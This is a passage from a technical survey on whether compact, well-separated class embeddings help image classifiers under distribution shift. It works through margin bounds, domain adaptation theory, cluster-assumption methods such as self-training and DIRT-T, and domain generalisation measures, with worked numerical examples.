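error on new images ≤ L_γ/ln 2 + (4√2 ΛK/√N) √( Σ_k (‖μ_k‖² + s_k²)/γ_k² ) + O(1/√N)

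Here μ_k is the mean embedding of class k, and s_k² is the mean squared distance of the class's embeddings from that mean, so a loose class has a large s_k. Λ is the maximum allowed length of the head's weight vectors. L_γ is cross-entropy computed after dividing each image's scores by γ_k, the margin assigned to its class k. For a fixed average margin, the best γ_k is proportional to the cube root of ‖μ_k‖² + s_k², so a class for which this sum is eight times as large gets twice the margin. MR² also adds a penalty that pulls embeddings of the same class together until their squared distance is about twice the average s_k².

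On CIFAR-100, MR² raised the accuracy of a ResNet-32 from 70.9% to 73.9%. The hardest third of the classes gained 5.2 points and the easiest third 1.4. Centre loss reached 71.3% and supervised contrastive loss 71.5%. The gain on ImageNet, with a pretrained ResNet-50, was from 75.2% to 76.9%. Separate runs on CIFAR-100 show which parts mattered:

- The same margin for every class gave 70.6%, no better than ordinary training.
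- Margins allocated by class gave 72.8%.
- The compactness penalty alone gave 72.3%, or 71.6% when it pulled without any slack.

So changing margins and compactness can raise accuracy on ordinary test images. But widening margins uniformly had no effect, and compactness helped more when the penalty did not collapse each class completely.

The bound explains less of this than it seems to. With 100 equally treated classes and 50,000 images, its second term is about 25 times the largest possible score of a typical image, divided by γ. Any γ large enough to bring that term below 1 flattens the scores and pushes the first term above 1, so the bound on the error exceeds 100% for every possible head. The bound can guide how to divide margin between classes, but it guarantees nothing about the error.

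The sum ‖μ_k‖² + s_k² also does not reward compactness in itself, because it is the mean squared length of the class's embeddings. For the two cats, it is 24.5 + 0.5 = 25, the squared length of (4, 3). If the cats moved towards each other along the circle of radius 5, s_k² would fall and ‖μ_k‖² would rise by the same amount. The MR² paper notes that the sum is constant when all embeddings have length 1, and switches to a different norm in that case.

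An earlier bound, from *ELM* (Jitkrittum, Menon and colleagues, 2022), does depend on spread. The paper studies datasets where some classes have very few images. For two classes, the bound contains a penalty on distances between embeddings of the same class, and the paper shows that lowering this penalty forces the within-class variance down. They reason that tightly grouped embeddings have similar scores, so a small sample estimates their average loss well. However, their proposition takes the classifier as given and doesn't account for fitting it to the sample.

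### A bound that covers shift

The margin argument also applies to shifted data. Suppose each shifted image is paired with a source image of the same class, such as a blurred photograph with its clean original. Let m be the source image's margin in the embedding, and let D be the distance between the two images there. No move shorter than m can change a correct prediction, so the classifier can be wrong about the shifted image only if D ≥ m.

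Now choose any distance t > 0. Where the source margin is above t, an error requires a displacement above t. Every error on a shifted image therefore comes from a pair with m ≤ t or a pair with D > t, and

target error ≤ P(m ≤ t) + P(D > t) ≤ P(m ≤ t) + E[D]/t

E[D] is the mean displacement. The last step uses Markov's inequality. If a fraction q of the displacements exceeds t, those alone make the mean at least qt, so q is at most E[D]/t.

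Suppose 5% of source margins are at most 2 and the mean displacement is 0.3. At t = 2 the bound is 0.05 + 0.3/2 = 0.20, so the classifier mislabels at most 20% of the shifted images. One can try other values of t and keep the lowest bound. If 1% of margins are at most 1, then t = 1 gives 31%, and if 12% are at most 3, then t = 3 gives 22%. Knowing the individual displacements can give a tighter bound than knowing only their mean. If only 1% of them exceed 2, the bound at t = 2 drops from 20% to 6%.

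Rescaling the embedding does not change this bound. After the tenfold rescaling used earlier, 5% of margins are at most 20 and the mean displacement is 3, so t = 20 again gives 0.05 + 3/20 = 0.20. For any scale factor c, the threshold ct in the rescaled network gives the same bound as t in the original.

Neural collapse gives the most favourable case. If source images outside the training set also collapsed onto their class means, all source margins would be equal, and setting t just below that value would remove the first term and leave E[D] divided by the margin. With the margins worked out earlier for full collapse, a mean displacement of a tenth of the class means' distance from their centre would then limit the error rate to at most about 12% with four classes and 14% with a thousand. Compact, distant classes would therefore protect against a modest shift. But Hui and colleagues found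 that test images from the same source don't collapse to this extent, so in practice the first term remains.

Estimating that term requires held-out images. If the threshold is fixed in advance and 10,000 held-out images are used, there is at most a 1% chance that the observed share of margins at or below the threshold is more than 1.5 percentage points lower than the true share.

The bound rests on two assumptions. The first is that each shifted example can be paired with an original example of the same class. Corrupting an image produces such a pair automatically, as long as the object stays recognisable. Sketches and photographs have no natural pairs, but if each class is equally common in both sets, any pairing within classes is valid, and one may use the pairing with the smallest mean displacement. If the mix of subgroups changes, even the best pairing may match examples that are far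 apart. For example, if a rare kind of cat becomes common, some of the new cats must be paired with cats of the previously common kind.

The other assumption is that displacement is small compared with the margin. Clean clusters don't ensure this. Displacement depends on how strongly the encoder amplifies changes in its input, and its size in practice has to be measured. If the wide margin depends on a spurious feature, such as a background, a shift that alters this feature may move embeddings across the margin.

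Bartlett and colleagues ran a small test of the mechanism by adding the same level of random noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins and to images with high margins. The predicted class changed in 5.86% of cases in the low-margin group and 0.04% in the high-margin group. Within one network, margin was a good guide to which images would withstand noise. The test doesn't show whether a second network with wider margins would withstand more noise, because the same noise could also cause larger displacements in that network.

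### The error no source margin controls

The standard theory of learning across domains compares whole distributions and needs no pairs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider two classes and a set H of classifiers, such as all linear heads on a given embedding. Apart from sampling error, they prove for every h in H that

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(S, T) + λ

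The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source data and how often they disagree on target data. Unlabelled images from both domains are enough to estimate d, because measuring disagreement between two classifiers doesn't require true labels. The last term, the joint error λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

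The proof compares h with that best joint classifier, h*. On target data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h disagrees with h*. The disagreement rate on target data exceeds the rate on source data by at most ½ d. On source data, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most the sum of its source error, ½ d, and λ, where λ is the sum of the errors of h* in both domains.

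If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both domains, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that one cannot hope to find a good target classifier by training on source data alone. Computing λ requires target labels, and source data cannot replace them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the encoder maps target cats exactly onto the source dogs at (4, −3) and (3, −4), and target dogs onto the source cats. The source error is zero, the source margins are still 3 and 4, and d is also zero because the two domains occupy the same points with the same frequencies. But the classifier mislabels every target image. Any classifier that is right about a point in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so λ is 1 and accounts for the entire error. Making the source clusters tighter or moving them further apart would not reduce this error.

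The pairing bound reflects the same failure as displacement. Pairing cats with cats gives distances of 6 and 8 against margins of 3 and 4, so the bound exceeds 100%. Because each pair must share a class, computing the bound requires target labels, as computing λ does.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, put margins into the domain bound and extended it to many classes. For a classifier f and a margin threshold ρ, here applied to half the raw score gap,

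target error of f ≤ source margin loss of f + MDD + λ_ρ

The margin loss is the sloping loss from the linear bound, so it penalises correct predictions whose margin is below ρ. The margin disparity discrepancy (MDD) is the largest amount by which any rival classifier's margin loss on target data exceeds its margin loss on source data, with f's own predictions used as the labels. Since f stays fixed, the search covers single rivals instead of all pairs of classifiers, which makes the MDD easier to turn into a training procedure.

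Wide source margins keep the first term of this bound low even when ρ is large. A large ρ also shrinks the additional terms, which are proportional to 1/ρ and account for the error of estimating from finite samples. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that beyond some value of ρ, no classifier can keep the first two terms low.

The remaining term in the bound is the joint error λ_ρ, the lowest sum of source and target margin losses that any single classifier in the set can reach. It does not depend on the trained classifier f. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be small when the set of classifiers is rich enough, but a richer set also gives the MDD more classifiers to compare with f, which can raise the MDD but not lower it. Raising the threshold ρ makes the margin loss stricter in both domains, so λ_ρ never decreases as ρ grows.

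## The case from the cluster assumption

The margin argument applies to a classifier whose boundaries stay fixed after training, while a second argument lets them move. Engineers often have plenty of unlabelled inputs from after the shift, such as thousands of blurred photographs from a faulty camera. If the classes still form clusters in those photographs, the gaps between clusters are good places for a boundary. The cluster assumption is that clusters and classes coincide, and the method works only as far as this is true.

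### Two forms of the assumption

The cluster assumption is that inputs in the same cluster tend to have the same class. It follows that decision boundaries should avoid regions where inputs are dense, since a boundary through the middle of a cluster would give two labels to inputs that should share one. The usual reference for this low-density form of the assumption is *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation* (Chapelle and Zien, 2005).

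Chapelle, Sindhwani and Keerthi (2008) illustrate the cluster assumption with two crescents of 100 unlabelled points and two labelled ones. Many boundaries separate the two labelled points, but only a few also stay away from the unlabelled ones. The boundary with the widest margin over all the points runs through the empty space between the crescents. The two tips of a crescent lie far apart, so these classes are not compact as measured by within-class scatter. The assumption requires a gap between classes and no gap within them, which is different from requiring compactness.

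### Entropy minimisation

Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, turned the low-density form into a loss. They add a term for unlabelled inputs to the usual cross-entropy on labelled ones:

L = −Σ_labelled log p_y(x) + λ Σ_unlabelled H(p(x)), where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when the classifier is undecided. In the cat and dog example, the entropy is 0.69 for an embedding on the boundary. It falls to 0.37 at (4, 1), where the raw scores differ by 2, and to 0.02 at (4, 3), where they differ by 6. The loss is therefore high when the boundary runs through a dense group of unlabelled embeddings, and training can lower the loss by moving the boundary into a gap.

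Training can also lower the entropy without moving the boundary, by scaling up the head's weights. Multiplying them by ten reduces the entropy at (4, 1) to almost zero. Grandvalet and Bengio therefore penalise large weights, which keeps the entropy near the boundary high. They also require the predicted probabilities to vary smoothly, because a function with abrupt jumps could give confident predictions at every sampled point and still change class right beside one.

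They tested the method on two Gaussian classes in 50 dimensions, with 50 to 200 labelled examples and up to 100 times as many unlabelled ones. The average error was 14.1%, against 14.9% for the same classifier trained on the labelled examples alone and 10.4% for one that had all the labels. The unlabelled examples thus closed about a sixth of the gap between the other two classifiers. As asymptotic theory predicts, unlabelled examples helped most when the classes barely overlapped.

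In another test, Grandvalet and Bengio broke the assumption by drawing the true class boundary through the middle of both clusters. The entropy method did about as well as training on labels alone, because cross-validation on the labelled examples set λ close to zero. Under a distribution shift this safeguard is usually missing, since the labelled examples come from before the shift and can't be used to check whether the assumption holds after it.

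### A shift in one dimension

Suppose the embedding is a single number. The left class fills the interval from −4 to −2, the right class fills the interval from 2 to 4, and the threshold is 0, so the smallest embedding margin is 2. A shift then moves every point 4 to the right, which puts the left class at 0 to 2 and the right class at 6 to 8. The threshold stays at 0, so the classifier mislabels every point in the left class except any at exactly 0, where the scores tie. Both classes are as compact as before, the gap between them is still 4 wide, and the Fisher ratio and silhouette score have not changed.

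If the same shift arrives in four steps of 1, a classifier can adapt to it. At each step, the classifier labels the new inputs with its current threshold and then moves the threshold to the middle of the gap between the two labelled groups.

| Step | Left class | Right class | Threshold used for labelling | Threshold after re-centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 to −2 | 2 to 4 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 to −1 | 3 to 5 | 0 | 1 |
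| 2 | −2 to 0 | 4 to 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 to 1 | 5 to 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 to 2 | 6 to 8 | 3 | 4 |

Every label is correct throughout, and the process could go on for a thousand steps. It fails if any single step is 2 or more, because some inputs then reach the threshold before it has moved. In terms of the pairing bound, the displacement has to stay below the margin at each step rather than in total. Tighter classes raise this limit: with the same centres and a half-width of 0.5, the margin would be 2.5, and the classifier could handle larger steps or update less often.

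After the single jump of 4, the unlabelled inputs still form two groups, separated by a gap from 2 to 6. But the old threshold labels both groups "right", so a classifier retrained on those labels would have no examples of the left class.

### Gradual self-training

Self-training is the general name for this procedure. A classifier labels unlabelled inputs, and a new classifier trains on these pseudolabels as if they were true. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analysed what happens when a classifier does this repeatedly along a slowly shifting sequence of domains. They consider two classes and linear classifiers that aim for a margin γ, so the results apply to a head on a frozen encoder. Let ρ be the greatest distance that any input has to move, within its class, from one domain to the next. If ρ < γ and the proportions of the classes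 stay the same, then, apart from an error that shrinks as the number n of unlabelled inputs grows,

loss after the step ≤ 2/(1 − ρ/γ) × loss before the step + α*

The loss is the margin loss from the linear bound, and α* is the lowest loss that any classifier of this kind can reach in the new domain. The factor is 2.2 when the shift is a tenth of the margin and 4 when it is half the margin.

The factors multiply over T steps. With a starting loss of 1%, ρ/γ = 0.1 and unlimited unlabelled data, the bound is 24% after three steps and above 100% after five. Kumar and colleagues show that the loss itself can grow exponentially by constructing an example in which it doubles every two steps, so 1% can become 50% within fourteen. If the classes are perfectly separable, as in the table above, the loss starts at zero and the bound stays there. Kumar and colleagues also prove a more favourable result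 for the case where each class is a round Gaussian cloud, the initial head is close to optimal, and unlabelled data are unlimited. Self-training then finds the optimal head at every step, so errors don't accumulate.

The experiments used a small convolutional network on two image datasets. In rotating MNIST, the labelled digits are rotated by up to 5 degrees and the target digits by 55 to 60 degrees, with unlabelled digits at the angles between. Portraits contains photographs of high-school seniors, which the network classifies by gender. The labelled photographs date from 1905 to 1935 and the target photographs from 1969 to 1973.

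| Method | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on target images only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images pooled | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The last two rows use the same unlabelled images, so the gain comes from taking them in order. The network had reached 97% to 98% on held-out images from the source domains but fell to 31.9% on the rotated digits.

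The method needs both regularisation and hard labels. A classifier agrees perfectly with the labels it has just produced, so without some pressure towards a wide margin, training on them would not change it, and the threshold in the table would stay at 0. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent supplies a little of this pressure by itself, but very slowly. When Kumar and colleagues switched off dropout and batch normalisation, accuracy on rotating MNIST fell from 83.8% to 45.8% (in a run that started from a different source model), and giving the network more images did little to close the gap. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) calls the conversion of probabilities into hard labels a small modification of the loss, but it matters here because a classifier already reproduces its own probabilities, so training on them would not change it. With such soft labels, accuracy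 on rotating MNIST was 44.1%.

Gradual self-training also requires each input to change only a little at a time. Kumar and colleagues tried a different sequence, in which the share of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees rose from 5% to 100% in twenty equal steps. The overall distribution changed slowly, but every digit that changed turned by about 55 degrees. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as with no intermediate images. Self-training along the sequence therefore does not help when a new kind of input is very different from the start and slowly becomes more common.

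### When self-training corrects its own labels

So far, self-training has at best preserved good labels. In practice it often produces a classifier that is more accurate than the one that supplied the labels. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, explain this with a condition they call expansion. Two inputs are neighbours if small changes or standard augmentations, such as crops, can turn them into the same input. A class has (a, c)-expansion if every subset V that makes up at most a share a of the class satisfies

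P(neighbours of V) ≥ min(c × P(V), 1)

Suppose 10% of the pseudolabels in a class are wrong and c is 6. The neighbours of the wrongly labelled inputs then make up at least 60% of the class, so correctly labelled neighbours make up at least 50%. A new classifier trained to fit the pseudolabels and to give neighbours the same label could keep the wrong labels only by spreading them to these neighbours, which would contradict at least 50% of the class's pseudolabels. Correcting the wrong labels would contradict only 10%.

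The theorem requires the initial classifier to be wrong on less than a third of each class, and c to be greater than 3 (if the worst class has an error share ā, then c also counts as at most 1/ā). It states that

new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × old error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

where μ bounds the share of inputs that some permitted change carries into another class. With an old error of 10%, c = 6 and μ = 0.1%, the new error is at most 4.2%.

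Separation enters this bound through μ, which stays small when the gap between classes is wider than the permitted changes. The classes need not be compact. Wei and colleagues give the example of Gaussian classes in d dimensions, where typical distances within a class stay near 1.4 however large d is. Up to a constant factor, the class means need only be √(log d / d) apart, which is about 0.03 for d = 10,000. The silhouette score would be close to zero, because an input is about as far from its own class as from the other. But each class is so thin along the direction connecting the two means that there is a sparse region between the classes. Self-training can use that region even though the usual measures of clustering would not detect it.

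The condition on the initial classifier is harder to meet under a large shift. After the jump of 4 in the one-dimensional example, the old threshold mislabels the whole left class, and expansion within that class doesn't help because none of its points have correct labels.

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, relax this condition for shifts between subgroups. Their example is a class "dog" that consists of poodles eating dog food in the source data and Labradors eating meat in the target data. They pair each source subgroup with a target subgroup of the same class and require expansion within each pair instead of the whole class. The initial classifier may be wrong on every target input. It only has to favour the correct class within each source subgroup, by a lead of γ over any other class (a share of predictions here, not a distance).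 The new classifier then has to agree with it on source data while treating neighbours alike in both domains, so that correct labels spread from the source subgroup to its target partner. For c ≥ 2, the bound is

target error ≤ 24 r μ / γ

where no subgroup is more than r times as common in the target data as in the source data. If r = 2, γ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1%, the target error is at most 9.6%. The price of this generality is sensitivity to μ. If 1% of inputs had neighbours in another class, the bound would come to 96%.

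Cai and colleagues tested this on ENTITY-30, where the subtypes within 30 broad classes differ between source and target. They adapted FixMatch, which trains a network to give a heavily altered image the same label as a lightly altered copy. Target accuracy rose from 56.7% to 72.6%, while source accuracy stayed near 91%. The training procedure that Zhang and colleagues derived from their margin disparity discrepancy reached 64.0%. On Office-31 and Office-Home, where the domains differ mainly in style, adding FixMatch to Zhang's procedure raised accuracy by only 0.7 and 1.6 points. All the ENTITY-30 networks started from an encoder trained to group similar images without labels. Cai and colleagues expected this encoder to supply the expansion, but the accuracies alone don't confirm that it did.

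### DIRT-T

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, built a training method for deep networks directly on the cluster assumption. It uses labelled source images and unlabelled target images, and has two stages. The first, VADA, minimises the sum of several terms:

- cross-entropy on the labelled source images
- a domain-adversarial term, which pushes the encoder to make source and target embeddings hard to tell apart
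- the entropy of the predictions on target images
- a consistency term V on images from both domains, which is the largest change in the predicted probabilities that any sufficiently small change to the image can cause

The V term supplies the smoothness that Grandvalet and Bengio asked for. Without this term, a flexible network could classify each target image confidently and still place a decision boundary right next to that image.

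The second stage, DIRT-T, drops the source images because the best classifier for both domains together may be a poor one for the target domain. In that case, the joint error in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues is large, and continuing to fit the source would keep the boundary in the wrong place. The current network serves as the teacher. A student starts as its copy and minimises entropy and V on the target images, plus a penalty on how far its predictions depart from the teacher's. After a fixed number of training steps, the student becomes the new teacher and the cycle repeats, moving the boundaries a little further from the dense regions each time.

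The table gives target accuracy after a preprocessing step that removes overall differences in brightness and contrast. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and STL is another set of small photographs of objects.

| Source → target | Source only | Domain-adversarial only | VADA without V | VADA | DIRT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → MNIST | 82.4 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 94.5 | 99.4 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 40.9 | 60.6 | 66.8 | 73.3 | 76.5 |
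| STL → CIFAR-10 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 68.6 | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL | 77.0 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.3 | – |

Entropy and V together account for gains of 9 to 26 points over domain-adversarial training in the first three rows. In the last row they add almost nothing, and Shu and colleagues left out the second stage there because the STL training set is too small to estimate the entropy reliably. Without the penalty for departing from the teacher, accuracy on STL → CIFAR-10 fell from the start, and on SVHN → MNIST it rose at first and then dropped sharply at intervals. These results come from small networks from 2018, and Shu and colleagues chose their settings for each task using 1,000 labelled target images, which would not be available in a truly unlabelled target domain.

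It is less clear which of the two terms is responsible for the benefit. *Virtual Adversarial Training in Feature Space to Improve Unsupervised Video Domain Adaptation* (2020) argues that consistency alone pushes boundaries out of clusters, whereas entropy minimisation merely makes a network extremely confident. Adding the entropy term to its consistency training did not improve results on video data. Shu and colleagues did not report a version with V but no entropy term, so we can't tell from their table which term matters.

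### Domains that stay apart

The domain-adversarial term in VADA reflects a common view that source and target embeddings must overlap before labels can carry over. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, found otherwise. They trained an encoder on unlabelled images from both domains with contrastive learning, which pulls together two random alterations of the same image and pushes different images apart. They then trained the classifier on labelled source images only. ("Collapse" in their title refers to merging the domains and has nothing to do with neural collapse.)

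Their explanation starts from four inputs, namely a clock and a butterfly, each as a sketch and as a photo. Two inputs are strongly connected if random alterations often make them alike. Let ρ be the connection of an input to itself, α the connection between domains within a class, β the connection between classes within a domain, and γ the connection when both differ. (These are new uses of the letters.) The contrastive loss keeps the directions of variation with the largest eigenvalues:

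- domain: ρ + β − α − γ
- class: ρ + α − β − γ
- mixed, with the classes reversed between domains: ρ + γ − α − β

If ρ, α, β and γ are in the ratio 5 : 2 : 2 : 1, these eigenvalues are 4, 4 and 2. A two-dimensional encoder keeps the two largest, which correspond to domain and class. Up to scale, the magnitude of each coordinate is the square root of its eigenvalue, so the clock sketch lies at (2, 2), the butterfly sketch at (2, −2), the clock photo at (−2, 2) and the butterfly photo at (−2, −2). The widest-margin boundary between the two sketches is the horizontal axis, which also classifies both photos correctly.

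In this example, the clock photo is 4 away from the clock sketch and the sketch's embedding margin is 2, so the pairing bound would give no guarantee. The error is still zero because the whole displacement runs parallel to the boundary. Bringing the domains together would not change the accuracy.

With the ratio 5 : 1 : 3 : 2, the eigenvalues are 5, 1 and 3, and the encoder keeps the mixed direction instead of the class direction. Source accuracy is still perfect and the four points are still well separated, but every photo gets the wrong label. So the condition for success is that α and β both exceed γ. Shen and colleagues prove a version of this result for many classes and many images per class, using a random-graph model of the connections.

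On DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other renderings, a classifier predicted an embedding's domain with an error of about 8% after contrastive training, against 14% after domain-adversarial training. Although the domains were easier to distinguish after contrastive training, it reached 44.9% target accuracy, averaged over 12 pairs of domains, compared with 45.8% for domain-adversarial training with the same augmentations and 37.7% for training on source images alone. From STL to CIFAR-10, contrastive training reached 75.4%, against 57.4% for source-only training.

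Evidence for the mechanism is decent but partly indirect. The estimated ratios α/γ and β/γ explained 78% of the variation in target accuracy across the 12 pairs, but that is few points for a fit with two exponents. An intervention on Living-17, another dataset with differing subtypes, is more convincing. Shen and colleagues discarded the images whose domain was hardest to tell, which presumably connect the domains, and target accuracy dropped more than when they discarded the same number at random. They also found that the directions for class and domain are almost perpendicular, with cosines below 0.02, but unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway.

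### How clean clusters end up with wrong labels

All these methods fail if two classes pass through each other. Suppose the right class stays at 2 to 4 while the left class drifts towards it in steps of 1. After four steps they touch, after six they coincide, and after twelve the left class lies at 8 to 10. The two clusters are cleanly separated again but in the opposite order, and a classifier that relied on unlabelled inputs cannot detect the swap. Kumar and colleagues rule this out in their Gaussian result by assuming that the class means always stay at least a fixed distance apart and that each step is at most a fraction of that distance.

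A class that consists of several clusters can be partly misclassified even if it never overlaps another class. Suppose the left-hand class has one group at −10 to −8 and another at −4 to −2, the right-hand class lies at 2 to 4, and the threshold is 0. After a shift of 4 to the right, the groups lie at −6 to −4, 0 to 2 and 6 to 8. The old threshold puts the middle group in the right-hand class, and self-training then re-centres the threshold at −2, in a gap as wide as the correct one. The boundary avoids every dense region and the entropy is low, yet half of the left-hand class has the wrong label. The theorem of Cai and colleagues allows such cases and limits only the total share of inputs in subgroups that go wrong.

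Clusters may also correspond to something other than the class. Grandvalet and Bengio tried to recognise seven facial expressions in 375 photographs that included several of each person. Two methods that rely on nearby images had error rates of about 63%, compared with 54% for a classifier that ignored the unlabelled images. Grandvalet and Bengio suggest this is probably because the nearest photograph often shows the same person with a different expression.

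An experiment by Shu and colleagues shows that strong clusters are little evidence against such errors. They trained a network to recognise human activities from Wi-Fi signals in one room and adapted it to another. VADA raised accuracy from 35.7% to 53.0%, and DIRT-T added nothing. They attribute this to VADA having already produced strong clusters in the second room. The network still mislabelled nearly half of the inputs in those clusters, and tightening the clusters further could not correct the labels.

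### Adapting while in use

Test-time adaptation applies these ideas to a classifier already in use, updating it on unlabelled inputs as they arrive, usually without access to its original training data. Gradual self-training fits this setting well, and Kumar and colleagues note that their analysis covers accuracy throughout the shift. The one-dimensional example shows that the classifier has to update before the inputs have moved as far as its margin. A camera that loses focus over several months leaves time for many updates, but if someone knocks it out of focus between two photographs, there may be no intermediate images to learn from. Small batches are also a problem, since even the whole STL training set was too small for DIRT-T's second stage.

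A frozen classifier gains much less from clusters, because their separation gives it only a fixed margin. When Shu and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a network trained only on MNIST, the MNIST digits formed strong clusters, but the network classified just 27.9% of the house numbers in SVHN correctly. After also training on unlabelled house numbers, VADA reached 47.5% and DIRT-T 54.5%, and the house numbers had begun to form their own clusters in the plots.

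## The case from aligning each class across domains

The methods in the previous section need unlabelled inputs from after the shift, which are often unavailable. An engineer who wants a classifier to recognise sketches may have only labelled photographs, paintings and cartoons. If the encoder puts giraffes in the same region in all three domains, sketched giraffes may well land there too, and the boundaries learned from the training domains would still classify them correctly. Much of the work on domain generalization follows this reasoning.

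### Variation and informativeness

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turned the idea into definitions. A feature φ in their sense is any function that maps an input to a single number, such as one coordinate of the embedding or a weighted sum of coordinates. The variation of φ over a set of domains E is

V(φ, E) = max over classes y and domains e, e′ of ρ( P(φ | y, e), P(φ | y, e′) )

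Here P(φ | y, e) is the distribution of the feature for class y in domain e, and ρ is a distance between distributions. The main theorems use the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a feature's values for cats are spread evenly from 0 to 4 in photographs and from 1 to 5 in paintings, a quarter of each distribution lies outside the other, so the distance is 0.25.

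Informativeness measures the separation between classes in the domain where they are hardest to tell apart:

I(φ, E) = average over pairs of classes y ≠ y′ of [ min over e of ρ( P(φ | y, e), P(φ | y′, e) ) ]

A feature that has the same value for every input has zero variation but also zero informativeness. A useful feature combines low variation with high informativeness.

### Why low variation is not compactness

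Variation measures how much a feature's distribution for a class differs between domains, which is separate from how widely the class's inputs are scattered. If a feature's values for cats are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in every domain, its variation is zero even though the cluster is very loose.

Ye and colleagues give the reverse case in an appendix. One class is centred at (4, 4) in the first domain and (4, −4) in the second. The other is centred at (−4, −4) in the first domain and (−4, 4) in the second. All four clusters are tight, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, but the two clusters of each class are 8 apart, and the variation of the second coordinate is almost 1.

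Suppose a linear head trains on the first domain only. The boundary midway between the two clusters is a diagonal through the origin, about 5.7 from either centre, and it classifies that domain almost perfectly. In the second domain, both class centres lie on this diagonal, so accuracy is 50%. A head trained on both domains can use the vertical axis as its boundary, which is 4 from every centre and classifies both domains almost perfectly. Each class's cluster in one domain is still far from its cluster in the other, but the shift between them is parallel to the boundary, as it was in the encoders that Shen and colleagues studied.

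### The error bound and its condition

Low variation over the training domains implies nothing about an unseen domain without an assumption that connects them. Ye and colleagues make this connection with an expansion function s, an increasing function with s(x) ≥ x that goes to zero as x does. A problem is learnable if there are an s and a threshold δ such that every feature with an informativeness of at least δ on the training domains satisfies

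V(φ, all domains) ≤ s( V(φ, training domains) )

If s(x) = 3x, for example, a feature with a variation of 0.05 over the training domains can have a variation of at most 0.15 once the unseen domains are included. For a linear head, the bound is then

worst loss over all domains − worst loss over training domains ≤ constant × s(V_sup)

V_sup is the largest variation in any direction of the embedding, and δ is the informativeness of the least informative direction. The constant depends on the number of dimensions and the maximum loss. Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For a broad range of expansion functions, they construct problems in which the best classifier for the training domains loses at least a constant times s(V_sup).

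The guarantee is much weaker for non-linear heads. Its bound raises s(V_sup) to the power α²/(α + d)², where d is the number of dimensions and α describes how quickly the tails of the embedding's distribution fall off. With d = 512 and α = 2, 0.01 raised to this power is about 0.9999, so the bound hardly changes with variation.

Learnability can fail completely. Suppose that in all training domains one class has a red background and the other a blue one, and that the unseen domains reverse the colours. Background colour then has the highest possible informativeness, and its variation is 0 over the training domains but 1 over all domains. Every expansion function has s(0) = 0, so none can account for this increase. The failure can't be detected from the training data alone, so learnability has to be assumed, much as a small joint error has to be assumed in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues.

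Ye and colleagues looked for an expansion function in Office-Home, a dataset with 65 classes of objects in four styles. They trained thousands of networks and plotted the variation of about two million features over the training domains and over all domains. Without a threshold on informativeness, no expansion function fitted, because some uninformative features hardly varied over the training domains but varied widely over all domains. An expansion function did fit when the threshold, δ, was 0.15 or more.

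This doesn't establish the theorem's condition, even for ideal clusters. In the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse, the direction towards one class mean separates that class from the other 64 but doesn't separate those 64 from each other. That direction's informativeness is 2/65, or about 0.03, so the theorem would need an expansion function at a threshold far below 0.15. The plot also required labels from the held-out domain, which an engineer wouldn't have in advance.

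In a more practical experiment, they trained 200 networks with five methods for each held-out domain and picked the one with the highest validation accuracy minus a multiple of its average variation. Compared with picking by validation accuracy alone, this raised accuracy on the unseen domains from 84.9% to 86.6% on PACS, from 67.1% to 68.1% on Office-Home and from 75.7% to 76.3% on VLCS, which combines photographs from four older datasets. Considering variation as well as validation accuracy therefore helps somewhat in choosing a network, but this doesn't show that training a network to have lower variation would help.

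### How HYPO works

Bai, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *HYPO*, designed a training method to reduce variation and increase informativeness, which they call separation. It works as follows:

1. The encoder and a small extra network turn each image into a vector, and dividing by its length gives an embedding z of length 1.
2. Each class has a prototype μ_c, also of length 1, which all domains share. Each new embedding of the class shifts the prototype to 0.95 μ_c + 0.05 z, rescaled to length 1. If the prototype is (1, 0) and the new embedding is (0.6, 0.8), 53 degrees away, the prototype turns by 2.3 degrees.
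3. A pull term, −log [ exp(z·μ_y/τ) / Σ_j exp(z·μ_j/τ) ] with τ = 0.1, draws each embedding towards the prototype of its class y. This is the cosine softmax loss with prototypes in place of the head's weight vectors.
4. A push term drives the prototypes apart. For each class i, it takes the logarithm of the average of exp(μ_i·μ_j/τ) over the other classes j. It is lowest when the prototypes form the simplex arrangement of neural collapse.
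5. In use, the classifier predicts the class with the nearest prototype.

When there are several training domains, Bai and colleagues add images of other classes from the same domain to the denominator of the pull term. A painted dog and a painted elephant can have similar embeddings because they share a style, and the added terms push such pairs apart.

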